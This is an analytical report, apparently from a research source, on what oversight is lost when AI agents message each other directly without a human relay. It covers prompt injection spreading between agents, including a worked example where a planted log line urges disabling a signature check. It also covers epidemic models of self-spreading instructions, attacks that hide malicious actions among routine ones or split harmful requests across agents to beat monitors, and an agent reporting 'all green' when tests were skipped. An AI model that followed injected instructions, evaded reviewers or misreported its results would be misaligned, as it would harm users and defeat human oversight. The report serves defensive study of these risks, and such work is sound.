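# What oversight is lost when humans stop relaying messages between AI agents

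## How messages pass between AI agents, with and without a person between them

AI agents pass work to one another as text, such as a plan, a piece of code or a question, which the receiving agent reads and acts on. In the simplest set-up, a person copies the text from one window and pastes it into another. Software now relays much of this text through the messaging tools of coding assistants, protocols that link different companies' agents, and files that several agents can open. A person relaying the messages could read each one first and decline to send it on. How much of that opportunity remains when software relays them depends on how the agents connect.

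### From one agent's output to another's input

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can plan, act, observe the result and continue. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent in this sense. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the software around the model its harness. The harness turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and turns the outcome back into text for the model to read.

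An agent receives messages from other agents through the same channel as the results of its commands. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run several copies of itself as a team. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the sending agent calls a tool named SendMessage, and the harness writes the text to the recipient's mailbox, a file on disk. The recipient's harness reads the file and delivers the message to its own model. The message takes effect at that point, because the second agent's plan can now depend on it. A *review point* is a moment when someone or something can inspect a message or an action and stop it before it takes effect.

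A *human relay* is a person who receives one agent's message and decides whether to pass it to the next agent, and in what form. A *direct channel* is any path by which one agent's output reaches another without a person handling it. It can be a structured request between programs, a message in plain English, or a file system that both agents read and write. Reid and colleagues count all three as the same kind of link, because through each of them one agent's behaviour can come to depend on another's.

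### Five arrangements, from most human involvement to least

Until quite recently, a person who wanted two coding sessions to cooperate ordinarily copied text between them. When Claude Code gained direct messaging in August 2026, MacRumors' *Claude Code Adds Cross-Session Messaging on macOS* (2026) described the benefit as no longer having to copy context by hand between terminal windows. A person who copies the text can read every word before the next agent does, and nothing passes between the agents unless that person moves it. But in the developer guide *Inter-Agent Bus*, ytrofr complains that copying and pasting is slow and leaves no audit trail.

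**A person approves each handoff.** Software carries the message but waits for permission. LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, lets developers build a workflow as a graph of steps, some of them fixed code and some of them agents. LangChain's *Add human in the loop* describes "interrupts", which save the program's state and pause it until a person has approved or edited the proposed step. A developer who places an interrupt at every handoff has a person check every message before it is delivered. Claude Code can also hold messages between separate sessions for approval. In some cases it does so by default, for instance when the sending session runs without permission prompts and the receiving session runs with them. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* explains that a dialog then shows the sender and a preview, and that the software drops the message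 if nobody answers within five minutes.

**An orchestrator passes messages while a person can watch.** An *orchestrator* is the program or agent that assigns work to other agents and routes their messages. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the guide to using helper agents in the coding agent Codex, describes a main agent that starts helpers when the user asks for them, routes instructions to them, waits for their results and returns one combined answer. The orchestrator or a helper is therefore the first to read any message. The user can open a helper's thread and read it, but the agents don't wait for the user before passing messages on. They do need the user for some actions. If a helper tries to do something that requires fresh approval, a request appears on the user's screen, and if no user is present to answer, the action fails.

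Most of the general-purpose frameworks belong here too. Microsoft's AutoGen was among the best known, but it now gets only bug fixes and security patches, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. Its successor, Agent Framework, reached version 1.0 in April 2026. It supports agents working in sequence, in parallel or in a group chat, among other patterns, and all of them allow human approvals and pausing a run (Microsoft, 2026). In CrewAI, an open-source framework, the developer gives each agent a role and a goal, and the "crew" then works through its tasks in order or under a manager agent. Whoever builds on these frameworks decides whether a person reads anything.

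**Agents message each other freely.** Codex moved in this direction in the spring of 2026, when a revision let agents with their own addresses message each other instead of communicating only through the parent agent (Vaughan, 2026, *Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI*). In Claude Code's agent teams, which are experimental and off by default, any teammate can message any other by name, and teammates pick up work from a shared task list. Anthropic also extended messaging to sessions that a user has started separately, and Claude may send these messages on its own initiative (Anthropic, 2026).

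Between ordinary sessions, no person reads a message before it is delivered. When it arrives, the user sees a dim one-line preview that they can expand, while the receiving model reads the full text either way. Earlier versions displayed the whole message. In auto mode, a program called a classifier checks whether each message is acceptable before delivery and can block it. In teams, a teammate working in planning mode must send its plan to the lead for approval, but the software grants approval as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through permission prompts.

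The main standard for messages between companies' agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. An agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff" (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Over 150 organisations back A2A. Its first stable version came out in March 2026, and in August it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP connects AI applications to tools and data, while A2A connects independent agents to each other (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). The foundation points out that A2A covers only the messages and does not describe what the other company's agent calls inside its own process. A person who read every message at one end would therefore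 still not see how the other company's agent arrived at its answer.

**Agents find each other through a shared store.** A *shared store* is a file system, cache, wiki or database that several agents can read and write to. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few organisations outside software development were deliberately connecting their agents. But agents working for different members of staff may still come into contact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. One agent leaves a note, and another opens the file an hour later and acts on it. Anyone with access to the store could read the note in the meantime, but they would have to know that it was there and that some agent would treat it as a message. There is also no sending step at which to check the note, unless the store has its own check, as when a codebase accepts changes only after a person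 has approved them.

### What a person in the channel can do

A person who relays messages between AI agents can see each message, stop it, rewrite it, say who sent it and why, and slow the exchange down. All but the last require reading the message. A person who pastes messages without reading them only slows the exchange. That limits how much can go wrong in a given time, but they cannot stop a message because of its content or explain afterwards why it went through.

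Software can provide some of the items on the same list. Claude Code labels each message between sessions with the sender's name, but not the reason for sending it. It also limits repeated messages, discards identical ones that arrive close together and queues at most 50 for the receiving model, so two sessions that fall into a loop will stop. Microsoft's framework lets developers insert code that intercepts and alters what agents do, which could include rewriting messages. None of these measures depends on a person understanding the message, and how much that matters varies with what the message contains.

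### Injected instructions

An *injected instruction* is text that someone plants in material an agent reads, and that the agent follows as if it came from its user. The technique is usually called prompt injection. For example, a web page might include an instruction for any AI system reading it to forward the user's email to a certain address. A person reading this would find it odd, but an agent may follow it.

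Language models have difficulty separating instructions from information because they receive the user's request, a web page and a colleague's message as parts of one long sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give some parts more authority than others, but the model still has to distinguish the two from the text. Conventional software can enforce some limits that no wording can override. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, gives the example of Meta's AI support assistant, which would send a password-reset email for any account to any address the requester supplied. He supposes that the assistant's reset tool accepted an account and an address as separate inputs. If the tool had accepted only the address, and ordinary code had looked up the matching account, no request could have paired one person's account with another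 person's inbox.

Messages between agents make the judgement harder. Reid and colleagues note that developers train language models to deal with a single user, and that an agent receiving a request from another agent tends to assume somebody has sanctioned it. Claude Code's designers try to counter this by telling the receiving model that the message came from another session, not the user. They enforce some other protections in code: a message cannot answer a permission prompt, and a command inside it arrives as plain text and does not run. But the rule that the receiving agent must not change its configuration because another session asked is an instruction to the model, so it works only to the extent that the model gives it more weight than the message.

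A person carelessly relaying messages between agents may be worse than a direct channel, because text pasted into a chat window arrives as the user's own prompt, with the user's authority and no label showing that another agent wrote it.

### One bug fix, four messages

Suppose an online shop rejects discount codes when customers type them in lower case. Three agents work on the fault: a planner that reads the bug report and divides up the work, a coder that edits the program, and a tester that runs the tests. This division of labour is ordinary. OpenAI's guide has an example in which one agent reproduces a fault, another traces the code responsible and a third makes the smallest fix. The four messages below appear twice, first relayed by an attentive person and then sent directly between the agents.

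| Message | Through a relay | Through a direct channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner to coder: change the function that compares discount codes, and nothing else. | The person checks the plan against what they wanted and can narrow or correct it. | The coder starts work at once. **Review point gone.** |
| 2. Coder to tester: the fix is in; it also alters a text-cleaning function that the login page uses; run the checkout tests. | The person notices the login page, and either sends the change back or adds the login tests to the request. | The tester runs the checkout tests, as asked. **Review point gone.** |
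| 3. Tester to coder: two tests fail; the remedy is to turn off the signature check on downloaded packages. | The person asks where this remedy came from, learns that it was a line in an outside package's log, and deletes it. | The coder reads the remedy as a colleague's advice. **Review point gone**, though a permission prompt may appear when the coder tries to change the setting. |
| 4. Coder to planner: all green, ready to merge. | The person asks what "green" covers. | The planner marks the task as done. **Review point gone.** |

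The third message carries an injected instruction. An attacker wrote the line in the log, and the tester repeated it without its source, so to the coder it no longer looks like something from outside. The fourth message uses "green", which the coder and the tester have come to use over many rounds, without being told to, for "the quick tests pass". A newcomer would take it to mean that every test passes.

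When agents message each other directly, the user can still review some requests through permission prompts. But a prompt comes late in the process and shows the user only a request to change a setting, which looks much like any other request, without the conversation that led to it. In Codex, users can open the thread the request came from before they answer, but they have to choose to do so. The table also assumes that a person relaying messages reads each one closely and asks good questions. This assumption favors relays, and experiments are needed to show how well people review what agents write.

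### Why developers take the person out

Speed is the most obvious reason to let agents message each other directly. An agent can get an answer from another agent within seconds, at any hour, while a person relaying the question has to notice it, read it and switch windows. The gap widens as the number of agents grows. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most work, and five agents make ten pairs that might need to talk. In one use it suggests, five agents investigate rival explanations of a bug and try to disprove each other's. If a person had to relay every rebuttal, the agents would soon spend most of their time waiting.

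Letting agents message each other directly also saves people's time, though it does not save computing. Agent teams use considerably more computation than a single session because each member is a separate running copy of the model. In large organisations, the labour saved could be substantial. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new employee joining a company, where a personnel agent, an IT agent that sets up access and a finance agent that sets up pay are all involved. If the agents cannot communicate with each other, staff have to carry the details between them. The paper also warns that handing decisions to networks of agents leaves fewer opportunities for direct oversight.

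The companies that sell these tools do not recommend them for everything. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can, because splitting the work too early creates more prompts, more records and more places that need approval. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) likewise recommends the simplest pattern that could work.

With many agents, though, the remaining approval requests become a nuisance. All the teammates' permission requests arrive in the lead's window, and Anthropic's guide suggests approving common operations in advance to reduce interruptions. Hylak expects that agents acting for different people will produce an endless stream of these requests, and that users will turn them off entirely. For the shop's three agents, that would remove the only remaining prompt where a person could stop the planted log line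 from affecting the signature check.

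## Theory: what a person in the channel can stop

A person who relays the online shop's four messages has four chances to notice that something is wrong. How much those chances help depends on how often the person catches a bad message, how fast the agents spread it, and how many other messages need reading at the same time. Simple models from probability, epidemiology and economics show how these quantities interact. The worked figures below are illustrations, and their accuracy depends on their inputs.

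### Checking the same message several times

Suppose a bad instruction must pass through n handoffs before it does harm, and a reviewer at each handoff catches it with probability p. If the checks are independent, meaning that a miss at one handoff doesn't change the chance of a miss at another, the instruction gets past all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3 and n = 4, that is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. So even a reviewer who misses 70% of bad instructions at each handoff would stop about three quarters of them over four handoffs.

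Most of that benefit comes from independence. If one person reads all four messages and misses the same thing each time, perhaps because they don't know what a signature check is for, the last three checks add nothing and 70% of bad instructions get through. Real cases presumably fall in between. Suppose that half of all bad instructions each have a 60% chance of being caught at every check, and the reviewer never recognises the other half. The average catch rate is still 30%, but 51% now survive all four checks (0.5 × 0.4⁴ + 0.5 × 1). In general, if some bad instructions are consistently harder to spot than others, more get through than you would predict from the average catch rate. An average from an experiment is therefore not enough to work out how much repeated review helps.

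An agent may also affect who checks it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models one person overseeing a long-lived personal assistant and includes a theorem that relies on independent checks. According to the paper, that assumption fails if the agent can influence which channel checks it. An agent that can ask either a person or another agent seems to have that influence.

Fatigue also links checks by the same person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. A guard program scored 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and sent the riskier ones to this reviewer. When the reviewer could handle 25 reviews before tiring, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The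 best policy sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when a guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When a guard sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, and the finding that too much review backfires follows directly from that curve. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, so the simulation probably overstates how well they perform.

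The formula also leaves out when somebody catches the message. Agents that have accepted a false claim go on to write plans and code that depend on it, and a late correction has to undo all of that. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that 1.0 rounds' worth of contaminated work had piled up when they intervened at the second step, and 3.9 when they intervened at the sixth. Because the contaminated work builds up over time, four checks in a row are worth less than one equally good check at the start.

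### When agents pass an instruction on

The formula follows one instruction along one chain. An injected instruction can also tell every agent that reads it to send it to others, and then the number of copies matters more than what happens to any one of them. Epidemiologists use the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model for diseases that people can catch more than once. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) lists its assumptions: infected individuals have a certain probability of infecting susceptible ones they meet, they recover after a time and become susceptible again, and the population size stays constant. An AI agent is "infected" while it follows the instruction and passes it on. It recovers when somebody resets it or when it drops the instruction.

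The condition for an outbreak takes only a few steps to derive. Let each infected agent contact k others per cycle, where a cycle is any fixed period. Let a be the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the recipient adopts the instruction. If reviewers intercept a share q of the messages, each infected agent produces k·a·(1 − q) new infections per cycle, as long as nearly everyone it contacts is still uninfected. Over the same cycle, a share g of infected agents recovers. The number of infected agents is therefore multiplied each cycle by

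1 + k·a·(1 − q) − g

and the outbreak dies out if this is less than 1, that is, if k·a·(1 − q) is below g. Rearranged, q has to exceed 1 − g/(k·a).

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 63% in tests of a self-spreading instruction. Its projection assumes five contacts per cycle and a recovery rate of 5%. The table keeps the success rate at a = 0.63 and the recovery rate at g = 0.05, and varies only the number of contacts.

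| Contacts per infected agent per cycle (k) | Share of messages reviewers must intercept (q) |
|---|---|
| 5 | more than 98.4% |
| 1 | more than 92.1% |
| 0.5 | more than 84.1% |
| 0.1 | more than 20.6% |
| 0.05 | none |

At five contacts per cycle, a reviewer would have to be almost perfect to stop an outbreak. At one contact every ten cycles, catching 21% is enough, and at one every twenty, the outbreak dies out even if nobody reads the messages. Cutting contacts to a tenth has the same effect as intercepting nine messages in ten. Slowing an exchange can therefore protect as much as reading it, and a person who pastes messages without looking at them may hold off an outbreak. Removing that person also removes this unplanned protection, and the loss may go unnoticed.

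This works only if the slowdown reduces the number of messages and agents keep recovering while messages wait. If software holds each message for an hour and then delivers it, infected agents still make as many contacts per day, only later, although the delay gives somebody time to find the problem and empty the queue. If agents drop a bad instruction only when a colleague's message corrects them, slowing the messages slows recovery too.

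The 21% is as sensitive to the recovery rate as to the contact rate. With k = 0.1 and a recovery rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, reviewers would have to intercept 92%. Such a low rate is plausible, because Xie and colleagues fitted a similar model to false claims spreading in teams of agents and got recovery rates between zero and 2.5% per round. But their agents worked on short tasks with no staff to correct their errors, so a company that resets its agents every night might have a much higher recovery rate.

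An outbreak can do damage before it dies out. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use R₀, the epidemiologists' term for the average number of agents that one infected agent infects before it recovers. If R₀ is below 1, the average outbreak reaches 1/(1 − R₀) agents, counting the first. With k = 0.1, intercepting 25% of messages gives an R₀ of about 0.95 and an average outbreak of 18 agents. Intercepting half reduces the average to about three. Anyone planning how many messages to intercept would therefore want to keep R₀ well below 1.

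### Where the contagion model fails

The threshold depends slightly on the order of events within a cycle. Zhang and colleagues convert their rates to continuous time, which in effect lets clean-up reach agents infected in the same cycle. The outbreak then dies out if k·a·(1 − q) is below g/(1 − g). With 5% recovery, this barely changes the interception rate needed (98.3% instead of 98.4%). The difference matters at 50% recovery, where, with one contact per cycle and no interception, they project that the infection dies out, while the simpler formula predicts that it spreads. They conclude that frequent clean-up can't prevent widespread infection on its own, since at five contacts per cycle between 37% and 58% of agents stay infected even if operators clean half of the infected agents every cycle. That conclusion depends heavily on their assumption of five contacts.

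The SIS model assumes uniform mixing, meaning that every agent is equally likely to contact every other, but agents in a team don't work like that. Xie and colleagues replace k with the spectral radius of the network of who reads whom, which is higher when agents are densely connected in loops. It is 9 for ten agents that all read each other, and 3 if nine of them communicate only through the tenth. The second team can therefore tolerate a success rate three times as high before an error spreads widely.

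How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks that connect agents through a hub, Xie and colleagues found that a false claim planted at the hub reached every agent, while one planted at an outer agent reached 10% of them in one framework and 16% in the other. A reviewer who reads only what the hub sends could therefore do far more to limit the spread of errors than one who reads the same number of messages at random. But the criterion fails for a one-way chain, where the spectral radius is zero and the formula predicts no growth at any success rate. A claim that each agent accepts 90% of the time would still have a 66% chance of passing through four handoffs (0.9⁴).

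*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 30 personal assistants whose users exchanged files, and found similarly uneven spread. Of the assistants that caught a planted instruction, 53% infected no others, and the 20% that spread it most caused 69% of the transmissions.

**Constant rates.** In the same simulations, an assistant infected early on infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, and the figure fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. The SIS model accounts for that decline, but not for the role of infected files. One infected file led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run, over 41 time steps, and an assistant that had been reset could be reinfected by a file still in circulation. Where agents communicate through a shared store, cleaning only the agents may achieve little. People carried every file in these simulations, but the instruction still spread because they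 weren't checking for it.

*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) studied how alarm spread through a simulated crowd of language-model agents during an evacuation. The SIS model matched the overall curve fairly closely, but no single pair of infection and recovery rates could reproduce both phases of the spread. The thresholds in the table are therefore best treated as rough guides to which changes matter most, not as targets for a particular system.

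### How much one person can read

Intercepting a given share of messages takes somebody's time. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation of a message board that OpenAI's agents built, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person 583 hours, or nearly 15 forty-hour weeks. The 30 seconds is a guess, and is probably too short for a message that contains code.

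A backlog builds up whenever messages arrive faster than people read them. At this speed, one person can read 120 messages an hour. If five agents each send one message a minute, 300 arrive every hour, and after an eight-hour day the reader is 1,440 messages behind. Reading only a sample avoids the backlog but intercepts fewer bad messages. Someone who reads a share s of the messages and catches a share p of the bad ones among them intercepts a share s·p of all bad messages. With p = 0.3, reading everything intercepts 30%, which is enough at one contact every ten cycles but far too little at five contacts per cycle.

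A human relay never has this backlog in the same form, because the agents wait and the person's reading speed limits the pace of the exchange. With a direct channel, the agents no longer wait, so a person who keeps reading at the same speed sees a shrinking share of the messages. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations partly restore this limit by setting a maximum review load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, adding delays, pausing agents or bringing in more reviewers.

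Adding reviewers may not be enough in the long run. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that receive large amounts of AI-written material, argues that hiring raises review capacity linearly at best, while the amount to review can grow at a compound rate. It proposes that submitters give something up in return for the review capacity they use. This could carry over to agents, for instance as a message budget for each task, although the paper is about submissions from an open population, not colleagues in a team.

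### Messages that are harmful only together

The calculations so far treat each message as good or bad by itself. Suppose the shop's planner asks one agent to export the customer list to a folder named "test data". An hour later it asks another agent to make that folder public so a contractor can download it. Neither request looks unusual, but together they publish the customer list.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally defines such cases as those where no single message achieves a harmful aim, but the combined contents of some set of messages do. An attacker can deliberately split a request and send the pieces to different agents. The paper also points out that nobody can list every harmful aim in advance, so a reviewer can't simply check messages against a list.

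The same problem affects safety checks on the agents themselves. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves it with a small example. One agent has capability A, another has capability B, and a forbidden result requires both. Each agent passes a safety test alone, but together they can reach the forbidden result. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such problems for decades. The paper's count of how often ordinary work has this structure may be more informative. Among 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks in which agents used several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. Perhaps hardly any of those combinations are dangerous, but a check that ignores combinations would miss a very common feature of the work.

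Even a perfectly accurate check of each message on its own would pass both of the shop's requests. A person who relayed everything would have seen both, and might have remembered the first when the second arrived. That view of the whole exchange was a side effect of one person doing all the copying, so it disappears if different people relay different channels. It also weakens as the exchange gets longer, because nobody compares all of the roughly 2.4 billion pairs among 70,000 messages. A human relay depends instead on memory and on a sense of what the work is for.

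Software could replace the person's view across agents. A *monitor* is a program, usually another model, that reads agents' messages or actions and flags or blocks some of them. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) note that a monitor attached to one agent sees only that agent's part, and that a monitor reading every agent's context would close this gap.

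They also prove that no monitor can be perfect. An agent could run a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent is safe, a checker would have to predict whether the first program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this for every program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, a checker could find the answer in principle, but this can take an impractical amount of computation. These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible agent, but they don't establish how well a monitor or a person can do on the messages that agents actually send.

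### Supervising a team whose work is hard to observe

Economists have long studied how an employer, the "principal", can manage workers whose knowledge and effort the employer can't fully observe. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that an AI agent supervising other agents is in the same position. Each of those agents has read things the supervisor hasn't, and the supervisor usually sees only a report of what the agent did. Closer monitoring reduces both problems but takes time and computation. This is a position paper and does not test its proposals, which include designing rewards so that agents do better by reporting honestly.

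The second problem affects human relays too. When the shop's coder writes that all tests passed, the person relaying the message sees only that claim, not the test run.

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*) gives the most developed mathematical treatment. In its model, a designer chooses how many agents to employ and how strongly to reward them. Each agent chooses how much effort to make, and the designer sees only the team's total output plus a random measurement error. Ray assumes that the variance of this error grows faster than the size of the team, because individual contributions get harder to tell apart. The agents dislike risk, so noisier measurement makes it more expensive to reward them for measured output.

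Ray proves that the best team size falls as measurement gets noisier. For example, if the variance of the noise grows with the square of the team's size, doubling its standard deviation cuts the best team from ten agents to five. The designer changes only the team's size, because the best reward per unit of output stays the same. Ray then adds a supervisor, which may itself be an AI agent. It can reduce the noise by spending resources on monitoring, but it needs a reward for doing so. When supervisors and workers vary in quality, pairing the best supervisors with the best workers is most efficient.

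If a human relay helps the designer tell who did what, removing the relay makes the measurement noisier, and the best team size in the model is then smaller. Developers tend to build larger teams instead, partly because direct messaging makes them practical. They may still be right, because Ray leaves out the time that agents spend waiting for people. The model also contains no messages, and its supervisor measures output more accurately but can't block anything, so the model doesn't show whether a planted instruction would get through.

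Ray's model assumes that agents are identical, averse to risk and motivated by pay. The justification for risk aversion is that a run of low payoffs could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down, which doesn't describe most coding assistants. There is some evidence that language models respond to incentives. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which their behaviour changed with the contract on offer and with what others could observe. But nobody can yet use Ray's model to calculate the right size for a real team, because that would require measuring how averse to risk the agents are and how quickly the noise grows as the team expands.

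## Studies of people who review what agents do and say

The formulas for repeated checks need a catch rate, and this report has so far assumed one. Researchers don't seem to have measured that rate for people who relay messages between agents, but they have studied people doing similar jobs, such as checking an agent's answers, approving its commands and reviewing its code. These studies give some idea of how much oversight human relays provided.

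### Checking an agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of twelve people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and keeps a trace, a log of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

In the opening study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only half of the participants noticed. Another participant, ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the agent had added only two. A person who relays messages and sees only an agent's report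 could easily make the same mistake.

The researchers then tested shorter summaries of the trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The participants' reasons are perhaps more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

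In the last study, the team combined the checklist with the full trace and added highlights and links between the two. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the plain trace for four answers and the new interface for the other four.

| | Plain trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
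| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface made participants faster at finding errors and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small difference in accuracy comes from two correct answers that participants rejected when they had only the plain trace.

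With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the checklists and highlights by hand, and software that generates them might do worse. Even 13 out of 24 may be optimistic for everyday work, because participants could open the websites and redo the task themselves, which several said they wouldn't normally do.

### How developers oversee agents at work

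Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the authors also worked. The developers described four kinds of oversight work:

- **A priori control:** setting limits and instructions before the agent starts.
- **Co-planning:** working out the plan together with the agent.
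- **Real-time monitoring:** watching the agent and stepping in while it works.
- **Post hoc review:** checking the result afterwards.

Letting agents message each other directly mainly affects real-time monitoring. A developer loses the chance to correct one agent's work before the others build on it, but can still restrict the shop's three agents beforehand, agree on a plan with the planner and read the finished code.

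The developers also took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and some assumed that an agent would follow its plan. A human relay who had the first habit would pass on the shop's "all green" message without questioning it, although nobody had run the login tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Interviews can show that people take these shortcuts, but not how many errors get through as a result.

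### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. People who use an agent have their own work to do, and must also judge each of the agent's steps as an expert would. The agent produces text faster than they can properly read it, so they fall back on quick, habitual judgements. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, and gradually lose the skill and their sense of what is going on. They are then least able to step in when it matters most, which Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, since developers often train models on human feedback and careless approval may reinforce the behaviour that people failed to check.

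This position paper draws on other people's research. The evidence that people's attention drops is good, as the approval data below suggest. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker because more of it comes from other uses of AI and automation. It includes early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay that way is quite different from reading messages between agents as a developer.

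Someone who relays every message probably keeps a view of the whole exchange, but probably also tires sooner than someone who sees only an occasional permission prompt.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate pauses and displays that help people reorient themselves. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and help them keep up their skills. They don't test these proposals. Experience with Magentic-UI suggests that testing is needed, because an interface designed to help people find errors mostly made them more confident.

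### How often people approve

Claude Code used to ask its user by default before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them.

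The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and why, and the user usually has an opinion about that. A permission prompt may show only a single command. The messages a person relays between agents can resemble either one. The planner's instruction to the coder is a small plan, and a person might well push back on it. A request to change one setting is more like a permission prompt.

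People also change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* summarises Anthropic researchers' analysis of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users seem to move from checking each step to intervening when something looks wrong. Part of the change may just be people adjusting a default setting to their taste, according to a caveat from the study reproduced in The Greek Courier (2026).

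Interrupting works only if the person can see what is going wrong, and a one-line preview shows them less than the full message would. The figures also don't measure how many interruptions prevented a mistake.

People's own reports of how carefully they review are of limited use here. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Just under half of the survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. How closely they looked depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, what could go wrong and how much time they had. Someone who usually relays messages between agents with care may therefore be much less careful before a deadline.

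### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It is hard to measure in skilled work because experts often disagree about the right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided this problem by choosing questions with two defensible answers and tossing a coin to decide which one the agent would favour.

Fifty specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, each analysed a dataset with Claude Code. They had to estimate how an advisory programme affected the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or discontinue the programme. The analysis involved four choices of method. The agent argued honestly for whichever option a coin flip had selected, and participants didn't know about the coin flip.

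They went with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its opinion had made no difference. The options the agent had favoured were enough on their own to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that.

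The trial measured deference rather than bias, since neither option was wrong. The participants might have resisted a plainly bad suggestion. Still, a person relaying messages would presumably offer little resistance to an agent that pushed the work in a direction its user didn't choose, as long as each message made a reasonable case.

People don't always defer to AI. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions didn't improve their performance. But a radiologist can compare a prediction with independent evidence from the scan, while a person relaying messages between agents often has only the message.

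### Habituation

*Habituation* is the loss of attention from seeing the same kind of request over and over. Companies that sell coding agents acknowledge it. Writing for one of them, Cursor, Gomes and McPeak say in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

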